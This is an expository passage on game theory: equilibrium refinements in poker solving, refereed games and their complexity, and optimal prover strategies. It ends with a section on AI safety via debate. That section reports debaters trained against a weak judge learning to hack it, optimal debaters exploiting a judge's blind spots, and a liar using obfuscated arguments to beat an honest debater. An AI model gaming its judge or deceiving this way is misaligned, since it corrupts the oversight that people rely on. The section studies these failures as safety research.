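It does not fix the gift example. Player 2 can give the gift with probability about ε/2 after hiding heads and about ε² after hiding tails. The definition allows this because each gift is rare enough compared with giving nothing at the same node, and it places no restriction on how likely the two gifts are relative to each other. A gift then almost certainly means heads, so player 1 may guess heads every time. The polynomial-time algorithms for the older kind of proper equilibrium are still the ones that rule this out.

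### Do refinements improve the guarantee?

If a program has solved the whole game exactly, refining its strategy cannot raise its worst-case payoff, because every optimal strategy already guarantees the value of the game and a perfect opponent never makes a mistake that would let the program win more. The poker program Libratus used no refinement.

In *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý measured how much refinements gain against imperfect opponents. The opponents included strategies from unfinished runs of CFR and models of human error. The worst optimal strategy earned significantly less than the best one. The refined strategies were typically close to the best, but they barely differed from one another. Even the simplest refinement did well. Computing it takes one additional linear program, which finds the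 optimal strategy that earns the most against an opponent who plays every sequence with positive probability.

Farina and colleagues object that the comparison between this simple refinement and quasi-perfect equilibrium is based on small artificial poker games and two particular models of mistakes. The refinement excludes only dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It excludes very few strategies in poker, because an opponent can usually still make a later mistake that would justify a strange move.

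During play, a program may try to improve on a strategy it prepared in advance by recomputing only the rest of the game, or subgame. Refinements can improve the worst case when it does this. The program doesn't know how its opponent has played so far, so it may add a move at the start of the subgame that lets the opponent either enter or take the payoff he could already get against the prepared strategy. Any strategy that gives him no reason to enter is optimal in the extended subgame, but these strategies can perform very differently in the full game.

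Kubíček and colleagues illustrate this with a version of matching pennies in which player 1 can also forfeit and lose 1. Her prepared strategy forfeits half the time and chooses heads otherwise. Forfeiting is always her worst move, but the prepared strategy is still optimal in the extended subgame, so solving that subgame may not improve her play. They fix this by making the opponent enter the subgame with a small probability, divided among his information sets according to how often his own prepared strategy would reach them. Only the added moves need forced mistakes, so this takes less computation than a full refinement.

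In January 2026 they reported tests on Leduc poker, a small version of Liar's dice, and Goofspiel (a bidding game) with five cards per player. For each game they prepared 25 strategies by stopping CFR early and generated another 20 at random. The refinement did not increase exploitability, often reduced it, and in some cases cut it by more than half compared with ordinary solutions of the subgames. CFR needed more iterations to converge, but stopping it early did no harm. In matches on larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, the refined method performed consistently well against the other techniques.

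Some subgames have only one optimal strategy, so a refinement has no alternatives to select from. If the prepared strategy for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, any change would earn less against scissors, so the opponent would enter the extended subgame with scissors. Always playing rock is therefore the only optimal strategy in the extended subgame, although paper always beats it in the full game.

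## Why refereed games can be decided in exponential time

In a refereed game, two provers with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and a referee with little computing time decides between them. With Koller and Megiddo's algorithm, an ordinary computer can answer any such question in exponential time without the provers. Later results show that refereed games can also decide every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in exponential time.

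### The referee and the provers

The input is a yes-or-no question written in n symbols, such as whether White can force a win from a given position on a very large chessboard. The referee and both provers can read it. The yes-prover argues for yes, and the no-prover argues for no. The referee is a randomized program that runs in time polynomial in n. It sends private messages to each prover, reads the replies, and then accepts (for yes) or rejects (for no). A prover does not see the referee's coin tosses or its conversation with the other prover unless the referee passes them on. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with introducing the model.

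For any fixed input, this is a zero-sum game. The yes-prover gets 1 if the referee accepts and 0 if it rejects, so the value of the game is the probability that the referee accepts when both provers play optimally. Suppose the referee asks each prover for one bit and accepts if the bits match. This is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, and its value is 1/2. If the no-prover saw the yes-prover's bit before replying, the value would drop to 0. The provers may therefore need to randomize, and Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, calls mixed strategies essential to the model.

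A referee can decide a problem in either of two senses. In the exact version, the value of the game must be at least 1/2 for every input whose answer is yes and below 1/2 for every other input. In the gap version, the value must be at least 2/3 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no, so the referee's designer must ensure that no input gives a value in between.

The gap matters to anyone who wants to learn the answer by watching the provers play. In the gap version, the prover who is right can win each play with probability at least 2/3, whatever happened in earlier plays. Gutoski (2005) notes in *Short Quantum Games* that repeating the game and taking a majority vote makes the probability of error exponentially small. After 360 repetitions, it is at most e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. In the exact version, the value may be too close to 1/2 for any practical number of repetitions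 to show whether it is above or below.

### From the referee's program to a linear program

A computer can decide the question without the provers by writing out the game tree and computing its value. Let p(n) be a polynomial bound on the referee's running time.

The tree starts with a chance node that tosses all the referee's coins. Tossing them early makes no difference, because the provers don't see them. For each string of coin tosses, the referee's program is deterministic, so the computer can run it. Whenever the program waits for a prover's reply, the computer adds a node for that prover, with one branch for every reply the referee could read. If both provers reply at the same time, the yes-prover moves first in the tree and the no-prover does not see her move. When the program stops, the computer adds a leaf with payoff 1 or 0.

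Each coin toss and each bit read takes the referee at least one step, so it tosses at most p(n) coins and reads at most p(n) bits of replies. The coins and replies determine the leaf, so the tree has at most 2²ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ leaves. No path has more than p(n) + 2 nodes, so the whole tree has at most (p(n) + 2) · 2²ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ nodes. The provers' unlimited computing power helps them choose a good reply but doesn't give them more replies to choose from, so it doesn't make the tree larger.

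Two of a prover's nodes belong to the same information set exactly when his view, which consists of everything he has sent and received so far, is the same at both. To keep the possible moves the same throughout each set, we can assume that all replies have a fixed length and that the referee contacts both provers in every round, with a blank message if necessary.

The linear program requires perfect recall, which means that the prover must have made the same moves at the same information sets on the way to any two nodes that share a view. This holds because a view includes his earlier replies and the questions he had seen before each one. He needs to remember only polynomially many bits, because the referee has no time to exchange more with him. By Kuhn's theorem, he can toss fresh coins for every reply, so he doesn't have to remember his earlier random choices.

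The running time of a linear programming algorithm also depends on how many digits the numbers in its input have. If the referee tosses r coins, every string of tosses has probability 2⁻ʳ, so multiplying all payoffs by 2ʳ makes them whole numbers. Each entry of the payoff matrix is then the number of coin strings that are consistent with one particular conversation with each prover and lead the referee to accept. This number is at most 2ʳ, so it has at most r + 1 binary digits.

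The computer now solves the linear program from the sequence form. The linear program's size is proportional to that of the tree, and solving it takes time at most a fixed power c of that size. Raising 2²ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ to the power c gives 2²ᶜᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾, whose exponent is still a polynomial in n. The whole computation therefore takes exponential time, so EXP contains every problem that a refereed game can decide.

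The solver returns the value as an exact fraction, which the computer compares with 1/2. The fraction can have exponentially many digits, so the value may differ from 1/2 by an extremely small amount, but exponential time is enough to write out all the digits. The proof therefore works for the exact version, without a gap, and for any other threshold.

### Three rounds of one-bit questions

Suppose that in each of three rounds the referee sends each prover a random bit and gets a one-bit reply. In the first round, a prover can have two views, one for each question. By the second round he has seen two questions and given one reply, so there are 2³ = 8 views, and in the third round there are 2⁵ = 32. He therefore has 42 information sets with two moves at each, which give him 85 sequences, counting the empty one, and 2⁴² pure strategies, or about 4.4 trillion. The number of sequences roughly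 quadruples with each further round, while the number of pure strategies grows much faster.

| Rounds | Information sets per prover | Sequences per prover | Pure strategies per prover | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 21 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 3 | 42 | 85 | about 4.4 trillion | 4,096 |
| 10 | 699,050 | 1,398,101 | a number with 210,436 digits | about 1.1 trillion |

For three rounds, the linear program has only 128 variables and 128 constraints, not counting the requirement that the weights be nonnegative. The variables are the no-prover's 85 weights, the worth of each of the yes-prover's 42 information sets, and the value of the game.

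An approximate method such as CFR is enough for the gap version. To tell a value of at least 2/3 from one of at most 1/3, we need upper and lower bounds less than 1/3 apart, so each prover's average regret has to be below 1/6. With payoffs between 0 and 1, 42 information sets and two moves at each, the bound of Zinkevich and colleagues is 42√2/√T after T iterations, which falls to 1/6 after about 127,000 iterations. For longer games, the required number of iterations grows with the square of the number of information sets, so it remains exponential. In the exact version, the error has to be smaller than the distance between the value and 1/2. That distance can be so small that the bound would guarantee a small enough error only after a doubly exponential number of iterations.

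### What slower methods would prove

The textbook method writes out the normal form, which has 2⁸⁴ entries in the three-round game, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Merging duplicate strategies shrinks this table considerably, because a plan needs only one reply for each list of questions. The prover can work out his earlier replies from the plan. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 such lists, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different plans. But with ten rounds there are 2,046 lists and more than 10⁶⁰⁰ plans. In general, a prover has exponentially many views and a doubly exponential number of plans, so the normal form gives only a doubly exponential time bound for deciding refereed games.

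Small supports give a better bound. To prove that the value is at least 1/2, one can list the pure strategies in an optimal mixed strategy for the yes-prover, with their probabilities. The list never needs more entries than the tree has leaves, so it is at most exponentially long. In the three-round game, the sharper bound for players with perfect recall shows that 43 pure strategies are enough. A computer can check the proof by finding the no-prover's best reply in one pass through the tree, so the problem is in NEXP. When the value is below 1/2, a similar list for the no-prover proves it, so the problem is also in coNEXP, the class of problems whose no-answers have such proofs.

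Having proofs for both answers doesn't give us a way to find either one in exponential time, and nobody knows whether every problem in both NEXP and coNEXP is also in EXP. Linear programming was once in the same position for polynomial time. Duality gave short proofs that an optimum was at least or at most a given number, but no polynomial-time algorithm was known until Khachiyan found one in 1979. For refereed games, we can use that algorithm to compute what we would otherwise have to guess.

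### Why the search needs so much memory

If the referee shows both provers everything as it happens, the game has perfect information, and a computer can find its value with polynomial memory. It still goes through the whole tree, but one path at a time. At each level of the current path, it stores only the best value or the running average so far, and it erases everything below a node once it has computed that node's value. The values are multiples of 2⁻ʳ, so they don't need many digits. Li and colleagues use the same argument to show that solving perfect-information games from their rules is in PSPACE.

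Refereed games with perfect information can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feigenbaum illustrates this with quantified formulas such as "for every y there is an x that differs from y". The no-prover picks the values of the variables that follow "for every", and the yes-prover picks those that follow "there is". The referee then checks whether the chosen values satisfy the formula. The yes-prover can always win exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. In this example, she can always win because she sees y before she picks x. If the referee hid y from her, she could win only half the time.

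Changing the rules of perfect-information games rarely changes their complexity class. Feigenbaum reports that the class remains PSPACE in both the exact and gap versions, and also when the no-prover tosses coins instead of arguing. The provers can also encode their moves so that the referee reads only a constant number of bits of a polynomially long debate, chosen with only about log n coin tosses.

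The depth-first search fails when the provers have private views. As in matching pennies, a prover's best reply depends on the opponent's whole strategy. He must also give the same reply at all nodes with the same view, even if the search visits them at very different times. So a computer cannot finish with one branch and erase it. For 100 rounds of the one-bit game with perfect information, the search would store about 400 numbers, one for each coin toss and reply on the current path. With private views, one prover's strategy alone has about 2 × 10⁶⁰ weights.

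This does not rule out a method that uses only polynomial memory. But such a method would imply that PSPACE equals EXP, because refereed games can decide every problem in EXP.

### The limit is exact

In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied how the class of decidable problems depends on what the provers know and remember. They proved that this class is EXP for provers with perfect recall in the exact version, but left the gap version open. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that the class is also EXP in the gap version if the referee can use polynomially many rounds.

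In a simpler case, the provers disagree about the result of a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps and whose memory fits into one message. The referee asks both provers what the memory contained halfway through. If their answers differ, it looks for the mistake in the first half of the computation, and otherwise in the second. After n rounds of halving, the provers agree about the memory before a single step and disagree about it afterwards. The referee carries out that step itself and sees who is right. This works for every problem in PSPACE.

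A computation that takes exponential time can also use an exponential amount of memory, and no prover can send the contents of that much memory. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's proof is based on arithmetization, which replaces logical formulas with polynomials so that a small disagreement spreads to almost every point. For example, two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree at no more than 100 points. If the referee compares them at a point chosen at random from a million, it finds a difference with probability at least 99.99 percent.

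Computing the value of a refereed game from the referee's program and input is therefore EXP-hard, and deciding whether the value is at least 1/2 is EXP-complete. So, without any unproved assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can do either for all refereed games. For some ε > 0, any algorithm that does must take more than 2^(nᵋ) time for infinitely many n, so a better algorithm could only make the exponent smaller.

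*Toward a general theory of quantum games* shows that the class remains EXP even if the referee is a quantum computer that exchanges quantum messages with the provers. The proof of the upper bound then uses semidefinite programming instead of linear programming, as *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) explains.

### How many rounds the referee needs

Computing the exact value of a refereed game is EXP-hard even if the referee asks no questions. This holds for games in which one prover names a row of a huge payoff matrix, the other names a column, and the referee computes the entry with a small circuit, then accepts with a probability that depends on it.

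These games are much easier with a gap. Lipton and Young showed that a prover can play almost optimally by choosing at random from a list whose length is logarithmic in the number of her opponent's pure strategies. Her opponent here has only exponentially many, one for each message he can send, so the list has polynomial length. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* shows that approximating the value is complete for a version of S₂P. In an S₂P problem, the side that is right always has one short message that wins against every message from the other side. This class lies between NP and Σ₂P, well below EXP as far as anyone knows.

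In a one-round game, a pure strategy specifies a reply to every possible question, so a prover can have doubly exponentially many pure strategies. The logarithm of that number is exponential, so the short-list argument no longer helps. Feige and Kilian proved that one-round refereed games decide exactly the languages in PSPACE.

| Communication | Exact version | Gap version |
|---|---|---|
| One message from each prover, no questions | EXP | S₂P |
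| One round of questions and replies | EXP | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |

Feige and Kilian's algorithm for one-round games guesses the probabilities in a strategy one at a time and reads each only once, so it never has to store the whole strategy. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, describes a more general method that repeatedly adjusts the probability of each reply, much as CFR does. The questions have fixed probabilities that add up to 1, so the total error does not grow with the number of questions, and the method therefore needs only polynomially many iterations. It can recompute earlier probabilities when needed instead of storing them, which keeps the memory polynomial. Gutoski could not make this accurate enough for longer games. In 2010 nobody knew the complexity class for any fixed number of rounds above one.

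Kol and Raz found a related tradeoff between rounds and communication for smaller computations. Two provers disagree about the output of a circuit with s gates and depth d, the largest number of gates that a signal passes through. The referee knows the circuit but has very limited access to its input. With r rounds, the provers and referee exchange about d to the power 1/r bits, times a factor that grows only like a power of log s. For a circuit of depth one million, the first factor is a million with one round, a thousand with two, and a hundred with three. Kol and Raz suggest using this method to check the work of two competing cloud services when at least one is reliable.

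### Provers who forget

The class becomes NEXP if only the yes-prover has imperfect recall, and coNEXP if only the no-prover does. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved both results, which hold with or without a gap. They match the NP-hardness of solving game trees in which one player has imperfect recall, because a refereed game's tree is exponentially larger than the input.

Turning the 3-SAT game into a refereed game shows why the exact version is so hard. The input is now a short program that prints any requested clause of a formula with 2ⁿ clauses. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NEXP-complete. The referee first tosses a coin and rejects if it lands tails. Otherwise it picks a random clause with n more coin tosses and asks the yes-prover for the value of each of its variables separately. She forgets each question before the next, and the no-prover does nothing. If the formula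 is satisfiable, the value of the game is exactly 1/2. If it isn't, her answers violate at least one of the 2ⁿ clauses, so the value is at most 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

The problem is also in NEXP, because the proof by small supports needs perfect recall only for the no-prover. However, the linear program no longer works for finding the yes-prover's strategy.

A prover who remembers everything but may not randomize can cause the same difficulty. Li and colleagues prove this with a game in which chance picks one cell of a grid with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, and player 1 sees the cell and names a colored tile for it. Player 2 sees nothing and names two neighboring cells, with a tile for each, such that the tiles' colors don't match where they meet. Player 1 gets 1 by default, 1/2 if the cell and tile in play are one of player 2's two pairs, and 0 if her tile breaks a rule about the edge of the grid or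 the first cell. Her pure strategy is therefore a tiling of the whole grid, and player 2 tries to guess a place where it is wrong. She can guarantee an expected payoff of 1 − 1/2²ⁿ⁺¹ exactly when a legal tiling exists, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

Two cooperating provers who cannot talk to each other are equivalent to one forgetful prover. Gutoski cites the theorem that two such provers can convince a referee of exactly the statements in NEXP, even if the referee asks each prover only one question and there is no opponent. This theorem includes a gap, which the simple 3-SAT game lacks.

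If both sides are forgetful, the class is at least EXP^NP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time if it gets the answer to any NP question in one step. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) also describes this result of Feigenbaum and colleagues. Their upper bound was higher, in the second level of the exponential hierarchy, at the exponential-time counterpart of Σ₂P. The later algorithm for game trees in which both players forget should lower the upper bound to EXP^NP for the gap version when each side is a team. It takes polynomial time with answers to NP questions, so on an exponentially large tree it takes exponential time with such answers.

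The difficulty disappears if we allow teammates to coordinate in ways that no real team could. Gutoski studies no-signaling strategies, which may correlate two teammates' replies arbitrarily as long as neither reply reveals anything about the other teammate's question. In the graph-coloring game, for example, teammates could always name different colors for the ends of a line, with each color coming up a third of the time at every point, even if the network can't be colored with three colors. With one round of questions and replies, the class for two opposing teams that use such strategies is only PSPACE. The problem is hard for ordinary teams because it requires finding plans that the teammates could agree on in advance.

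## What an optimal debater strategy looks like

The linear program used to show that refereed games are in EXP also computes an optimal strategy for each prover. Its variables are realization weights, and the ratios of these weights give the probability of each reply at each of a prover's views. An optimal strategy is therefore a table with one row per view. In each round the prover finds the row that matches everything she has sent and received so far, draws a reply with the probabilities listed there, and sends it.

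The debater doesn't need to know what the referee has asked her opponent or what he has answered, because the probabilities in the table allow for every strategy he might use. She doesn't need a plan for the whole debate, and she can forget her earlier random numbers. But her earlier replies are part of her view, and her next reply may have to depend on them.

By complementary slackness, every reply she uses must be a best reply to her opponent's optimal strategy. If she mixes two replies at the same view, both must give her the same chance of winning against that strategy. Mixing them doesn't improve that chance, but she does it because other opponents could exploit a fixed choice.

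### One false step among five

Suppose the correct answer to the question is no. The yes-prover has to defend the wrong answer with a five-step argument, and at least one step must be false. She sends the argument privately to the referee, who has time to check only two steps. Without seeing the argument, the no-prover privately tells the referee which two to check. The referee rejects if either is false and accepts otherwise. A second false step would only make the yes-prover easier to catch, so she chooses just one of the five steps to make false. The no-prover chooses one of the ten possible pairs to check.

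If he picks one of the ten pairs uniformly at random, each step is in four of them, so he finds the false step with probability 2/5 wherever she puts it. If she puts it in each position with probability 1/5, any pair he names contains it with probability 2/5. He can guarantee 2/5 and she can prevent him from doing better, so both strategies are optimal. The referee then accepts the wrong answer with probability 3/5.

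She has no other optimal strategy. If her five probabilities are not all equal, the two largest add up to more than 2/5, and he can catch her with that probability by naming those two steps. For example, if she puts the false step last 30 percent of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other four positions, he can catch her with probability 0.3 + 0.175 = 0.475.

He has more freedom, because his strategy is optimal exactly when he names each of the five steps with probability 2/5. The five probabilities always add up to 2, so the smallest is at most 2/5. He could also arrange the steps in a circle and choose at random among the five pairs of neighbors. But if he names step 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.35, she avoids step 1 and he catches her only 35 percent of the time. If he always names the same pair, she avoids both steps and he never catches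 her.

The referee may also ask him for the two steps one at a time. He then picks the first uniformly at random and the second uniformly from the remaining four, so he must remember the first. If he forgot it and drew again from all five, he would sometimes pick the same step twice, and his chance of finding the false step would drop to 1 − (4/5)² = 36 percent. He could avoid repeats by taking the first step from one group and the second from another, but he would not check every step equally often, because five steps cannot be split into two equal groups.

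Against the no-prover's optimal strategy, all five positions give her the same 3/5 chance of escaping, so her optimal strategy can use all of them. Suppose the referee now always checks step 5 in addition to the step the no-prover names. She would certainly lose if she put the false step there, so she never does. The provers then play the same game on the other four steps, and he finds the false one with probability 1/2.

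In the original game, the referee has a 3/5 chance of accepting a wrong answer, but the gap version allows at most 1/3. The referee can lower this chance by asking for three separate arguments and rejecting if any check fails. Each argument needs its own false step, so the yes-prover avoids detection with probability (3/5)³, or about 22 percent.

### Letting the referee supply the randomness

The no-prover in this example does not know where the false step is, so the referee could do just as well alone by picking two steps at random. If the referee showed him the argument, he would name the false step every time, without randomizing.

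Kol and Raz use the provers' knowledge, but only the referee randomizes. In their one-round protocol, two provers disagree about the output of a circuit. The referee asks each for polynomials that describe the values of the gates along certain curves, lines or points. The curves it sends to one prover cross the lines and points it sends to the other at secret random places, where the referee compares the answers. Each prover learns nothing from its questions about where the referee will test its polynomials. A false polynomial agrees with the true one at only a few points, so it will probably fail the comparison.

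The prover who is right can send the true polynomials, which the referee's questions determine. This pure strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 1/log s for a circuit with s gates, and computing the replies takes time polynomial in s. The prover can therefore play near-optimally without randomizing if the referee's questions are unpredictable enough.

### Rounding the table

An optimal table for 100 rounds of one-bit questions and replies has about 10⁶⁰ rows, but the prover uses only 100 of them in any one play.

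The exact probabilities in a row can be fractions with exponentially many digits, but a prover can round them and remain near-optimal. Suppose she rounds the probability of replying 1 in every row to the nearest multiple of 2⁻²⁰, while a copy of her uses the exact table and the same random numbers. The two differ at any one reply with probability at most 2⁻²¹, so over 100 replies they differ somewhere with probability at most 100 × 2⁻²¹, or about one in 21,000. The outcome can change only if they differ, so rounding lowers her guaranteed probability of winning by at most that much.

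For longer messages, she can choose the bits one at a time, treating the bits she has already written as part of her view. The errors only add up over the polynomially many bits, and each extra binary digit in the table halves their total. Storing each probability to polynomially many digits therefore makes the loss exponentially small. A loss this small is harmless in the gap version, but in the exact version even a tiny loss can push a value of exactly 1/2 below the threshold.

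Rounding shortens each entry but doesn't reduce the number of rows.

### Short lists of pure strategies

A near-optimal prover can also shorten her strategy by choosing uniformly from a short list of pure strategies. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that if she accepts a loss of ε and her opponent has N pure strategies, a list of about

ln N / (2ε²)

pure strategies is enough, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Althöfer found the same result independently.

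In the proof, we draw a list of k pure strategies independently at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one strategy of the opponent, the list's average payoff is the average of k independent numbers, each with an expected value at least the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average falls short of the game's value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1/N if k is larger than ln N / (2ε²). The probability that the list falls short by ε or more against at least one of the opponent's N strategies is therefore less than 1, so there is a list whose average payoff is greater than the game's value minus ε against all of them.

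Suppose each prover sends a single 100-bit message and the referee asks no questions. The opponent then has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies, but a list of 3,466 messages comes within 0.1 of the optimum. Doubling the length of the opponent's messages only doubles the length of the list.

With many rounds of questions, the same formula no longer gives a short list. In ten rounds of one-bit questions, the opponent has 2²⁰⁴⁶ different plans. The bound for a loss of 0.1 is about 71,000 pure strategies, each a table of 2,046 replies. With twenty rounds, it is about 73 million strategies, each with about two million replies.

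The proof gives no method for finding the list. *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* derives a simple one that adds one pure strategy at a time, each time choosing the one that does best against the opposing strategies that have done best against the list so far. In the five-step game, the no-prover would add the two steps he has checked least often. Starting with 1 and 2, he adds 3 and 4, then 5 and 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. Each step is now in two of the five pairs, so choosing one of the pairs at random is exactly optimal.

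The method becomes impractical when there are too many messages to compare one by one. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* solves this problem for games in which each side chooses one message and a small circuit computes the payoff. Its algorithm simulates repeated play in which one side starts by giving every message equal probability, then after each round lowers the probability of every message that lost to the opponent's latest reply. There are exponentially many messages, but the algorithm never writes out their probabilities because the circuit and the opponent's past replies determine them.

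To draw a message from this mix and find a good reply to it, the algorithm needs answers to NP questions. After polynomially many rounds, it has a short list for each side. It then checks what each list guarantees and returns the lists only if the two guarantees are close, so it never returns a bad list. Otherwise it reports failure, which happens only with small probability.

Short lists also explain why these games with a gap are in S₂P, where the side that is right needs a single winning message. Each prover sends a list instead of one message, and a new referee computes the average payoff over all pairs from the two lists. The side that is right has a list that wins against any list the other side sends. Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, extend the sampling argument to games in which one prover sends an ordinary message and the other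 sends a quantum state. Only the ordinary message has to come from a short list.

The error here is a fixed distance such as 0.1. Approximating the value to within a fixed percentage is probably harder, because it requires distinguishing zero from a tiny positive value. Suppose the no-prover names y, the yes-prover names a 100-bit z, and she wins if the two fit together. If every y has a fitting z, she can name a random z and win with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If some y has no fitting z, he can name that y, and the value is zero. A percentage approximation would therefore decide whether every y has a fitting z. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* notes that such an approximation can be computed in polynomial memory.

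### How much computing power a prover needs

The provers may have unlimited computing power, but exponential time is enough for them to solve the linear program before the debate starts. Polynomial memory is a stricter limit, and whether it is enough depends on what the provers can see.

In a debate with perfect information, the provers can play optimally with polynomial memory and without randomizing. A prover can find her best message by depth-first search each time she replies, so she never has to store the whole table of replies.

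If provers with polynomial memory could always play near-optimally in games with private views and many rounds, PSPACE would equal EXP. To see why, take an EXP-complete problem and a refereed game that decides it with a gap. Suppose each prover could use polynomial memory to compute the probabilities of its next message from only the input and its view, and that the resulting strategies came within 0.1 of optimal.

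A single computer with polynomial memory could then simulate the referee and both provers. It would go through all coin tosses and messages one path at a time, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths on which the referee accepts. The yes-prover's guarantee makes this total at least 2/3 − 0.1 (about 0.57) when the answer is yes, and the no-prover's guarantee keeps it to at most 1/3 + 0.1 (about 0.43) when the answer is no. The computer could therefore decide an EXP-complete problem in polynomial memory, which would make PSPACE equal to EXP. Most complexity theorists believe the two differ, though nobody has proved it.

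The same conclusion would follow even if just the yes-prover could play near-optimally in polynomial memory. Once her strategy is fixed, the no-prover faces a one-player game with perfect recall. A depth-first search through his views uses polynomial memory to find the lowest probability of acceptance he can achieve. That probability is at least 0.57 if the answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no.

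Giving the provers help in advance would not avoid the problem either. Suppose that for every input, someone with unlimited power could write a short, fast randomized program that plays near-optimally for the side that is right. Each prover could then send the referee a program in a single message, and the referee could run the two programs against each other without asking any questions. This would put every problem in EXP in S₂P, which complexity theorists consider even less likely than PSPACE being equal to EXP.

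| Game, with a gap | Does near-optimal play require randomizing? | Computing power that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | no | polynomial memory |
| One message from each prover, no questions | no | randomized polynomial time with answers to NP questions |
| Many rounds with private views | sometimes | exponential time |

If there is a gap, the referee can ask for whole lists, and the side that is right can always send the same winning list. This is why the second row differs from matching pennies, which also consists of one message from each player but requires randomizing. Matching pennies has a value of 1/2, so it has no gap.

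### Right answers and false messages

The conditions in Gutoski's definition of a refereed game concern only the probability of each verdict, so an optimal prover may send false messages even when it is arguing for the correct answer.

An optimal strategy may even require the yes-prover to send a flawed argument when the right answer is yes. Suppose the referee's check is imperfect, and the only sound five-step argument contains a true step that fails it. The yes-prover also knows an argument with a false step that passes. If the no-prover names two steps at random for the referee to check, the sound argument succeeds with probability 3/5 and the flawed one always succeeds. The yes-prover's optimal strategy is therefore to send the flawed argument, which always leads the referee to the right answer.

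Researchers who design protocols usually assume that one prover is honest. Kol and Raz assume that the prover who is right is honest and allow the other to do anything. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, make a similar assumption for a setting where a learner consults two competing provers, for example to find out which of two opaque models is better. If the honest strategy provably wins with high probability, a prover on the right side can tell the truth with little risk of losing. She might still lie, because a dishonest strategy might win equally often or slightly more often.

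Optimality also allows her to waste an opponent's mistake, which is the flaw that Miltersen and Sørensen set out to remove.

The losing side's messages can be almost arbitrary. If the right answer is yes and the yes-prover sends five true steps to a referee who checks them correctly, the referee accepts whichever two steps the no-prover names. All the no-prover's strategies are therefore optimal, including always naming steps 1 and 2. More generally, if one prover can win with probability at least 1 − δ, every strategy of the other is within δ of optimal. When the referee repeats a game with a gap 360 times and takes a majority vote, δ is about two in a billion, so a losing prover who sends random symbols in every repetition does almost as well as one who plays optimally.

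## What carries over to trained AI debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum because each system tries to maximize its own chance of winning. The systems train by self-play, against copies of themselves, in the hope that this approximates optimal play. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiments.

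### Where hidden information comes in

Both debaters see every statement, so the basic game has perfect information. Irving and colleagues show that the game can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally and the judge runs in polynomial time. As in other refereed games with perfect information, the debaters don't need to randomize.

Irving and colleagues nevertheless refer to Nash equilibria rather than optimal play. In one variant, the debaters speak simultaneously so that neither benefits from going first or last. They may then have to randomize, as in matching pennies. A debater with too little computing power to work out its opponent's reasoning may also play a game of perfect information as if something were hidden. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers the other's neural network computed on earlier turns.

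The digit experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" approximated optimal play by tree search, with 10,000 simulations per move, instead of training the debaters. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a judge, six in total. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had named in advance. The judge recognized 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels but ruled for the correct digit in 88.9 percent of debates. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest program won 74.4 percent of debates.

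### The judge

A language model with frozen weights and limited input is a fixed, fast procedure. If it judges the debate, each question defines a refereed game whose value the linear program could in principle compute. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a weak judge of this kind, frozen while stronger debaters train.

The value of the game is only the probability that this particular judge rules for yes when both sides play optimally. If the judge has a blind spot, optimal debaters exploit it. The EXP upper bound applies to bad judges as well as good ones, so it doesn't show that the winner is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a weaker judge has raised accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

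Human judges match the theory less closely. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Random errors should average out over many training debates, but the debaters learn to exploit systematic ones.

The proof that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP does not carry over easily either. Feige and Kilian's method turns a computation into polynomials, which requires access to its individual steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls it implausible that such methods would work for human judgment, because someone would have to "read the code" behind it. Debate theorists usually model human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers.

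### Debaters with limited computing power

An honest debater can win only if it finds the winning reply. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a liar can prevent this. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes, but the liar claims that it is prime. The liar splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of these two claims must be false. But to know reliably which claim to attack, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no published algorithm for ordinary computers does this quickly.

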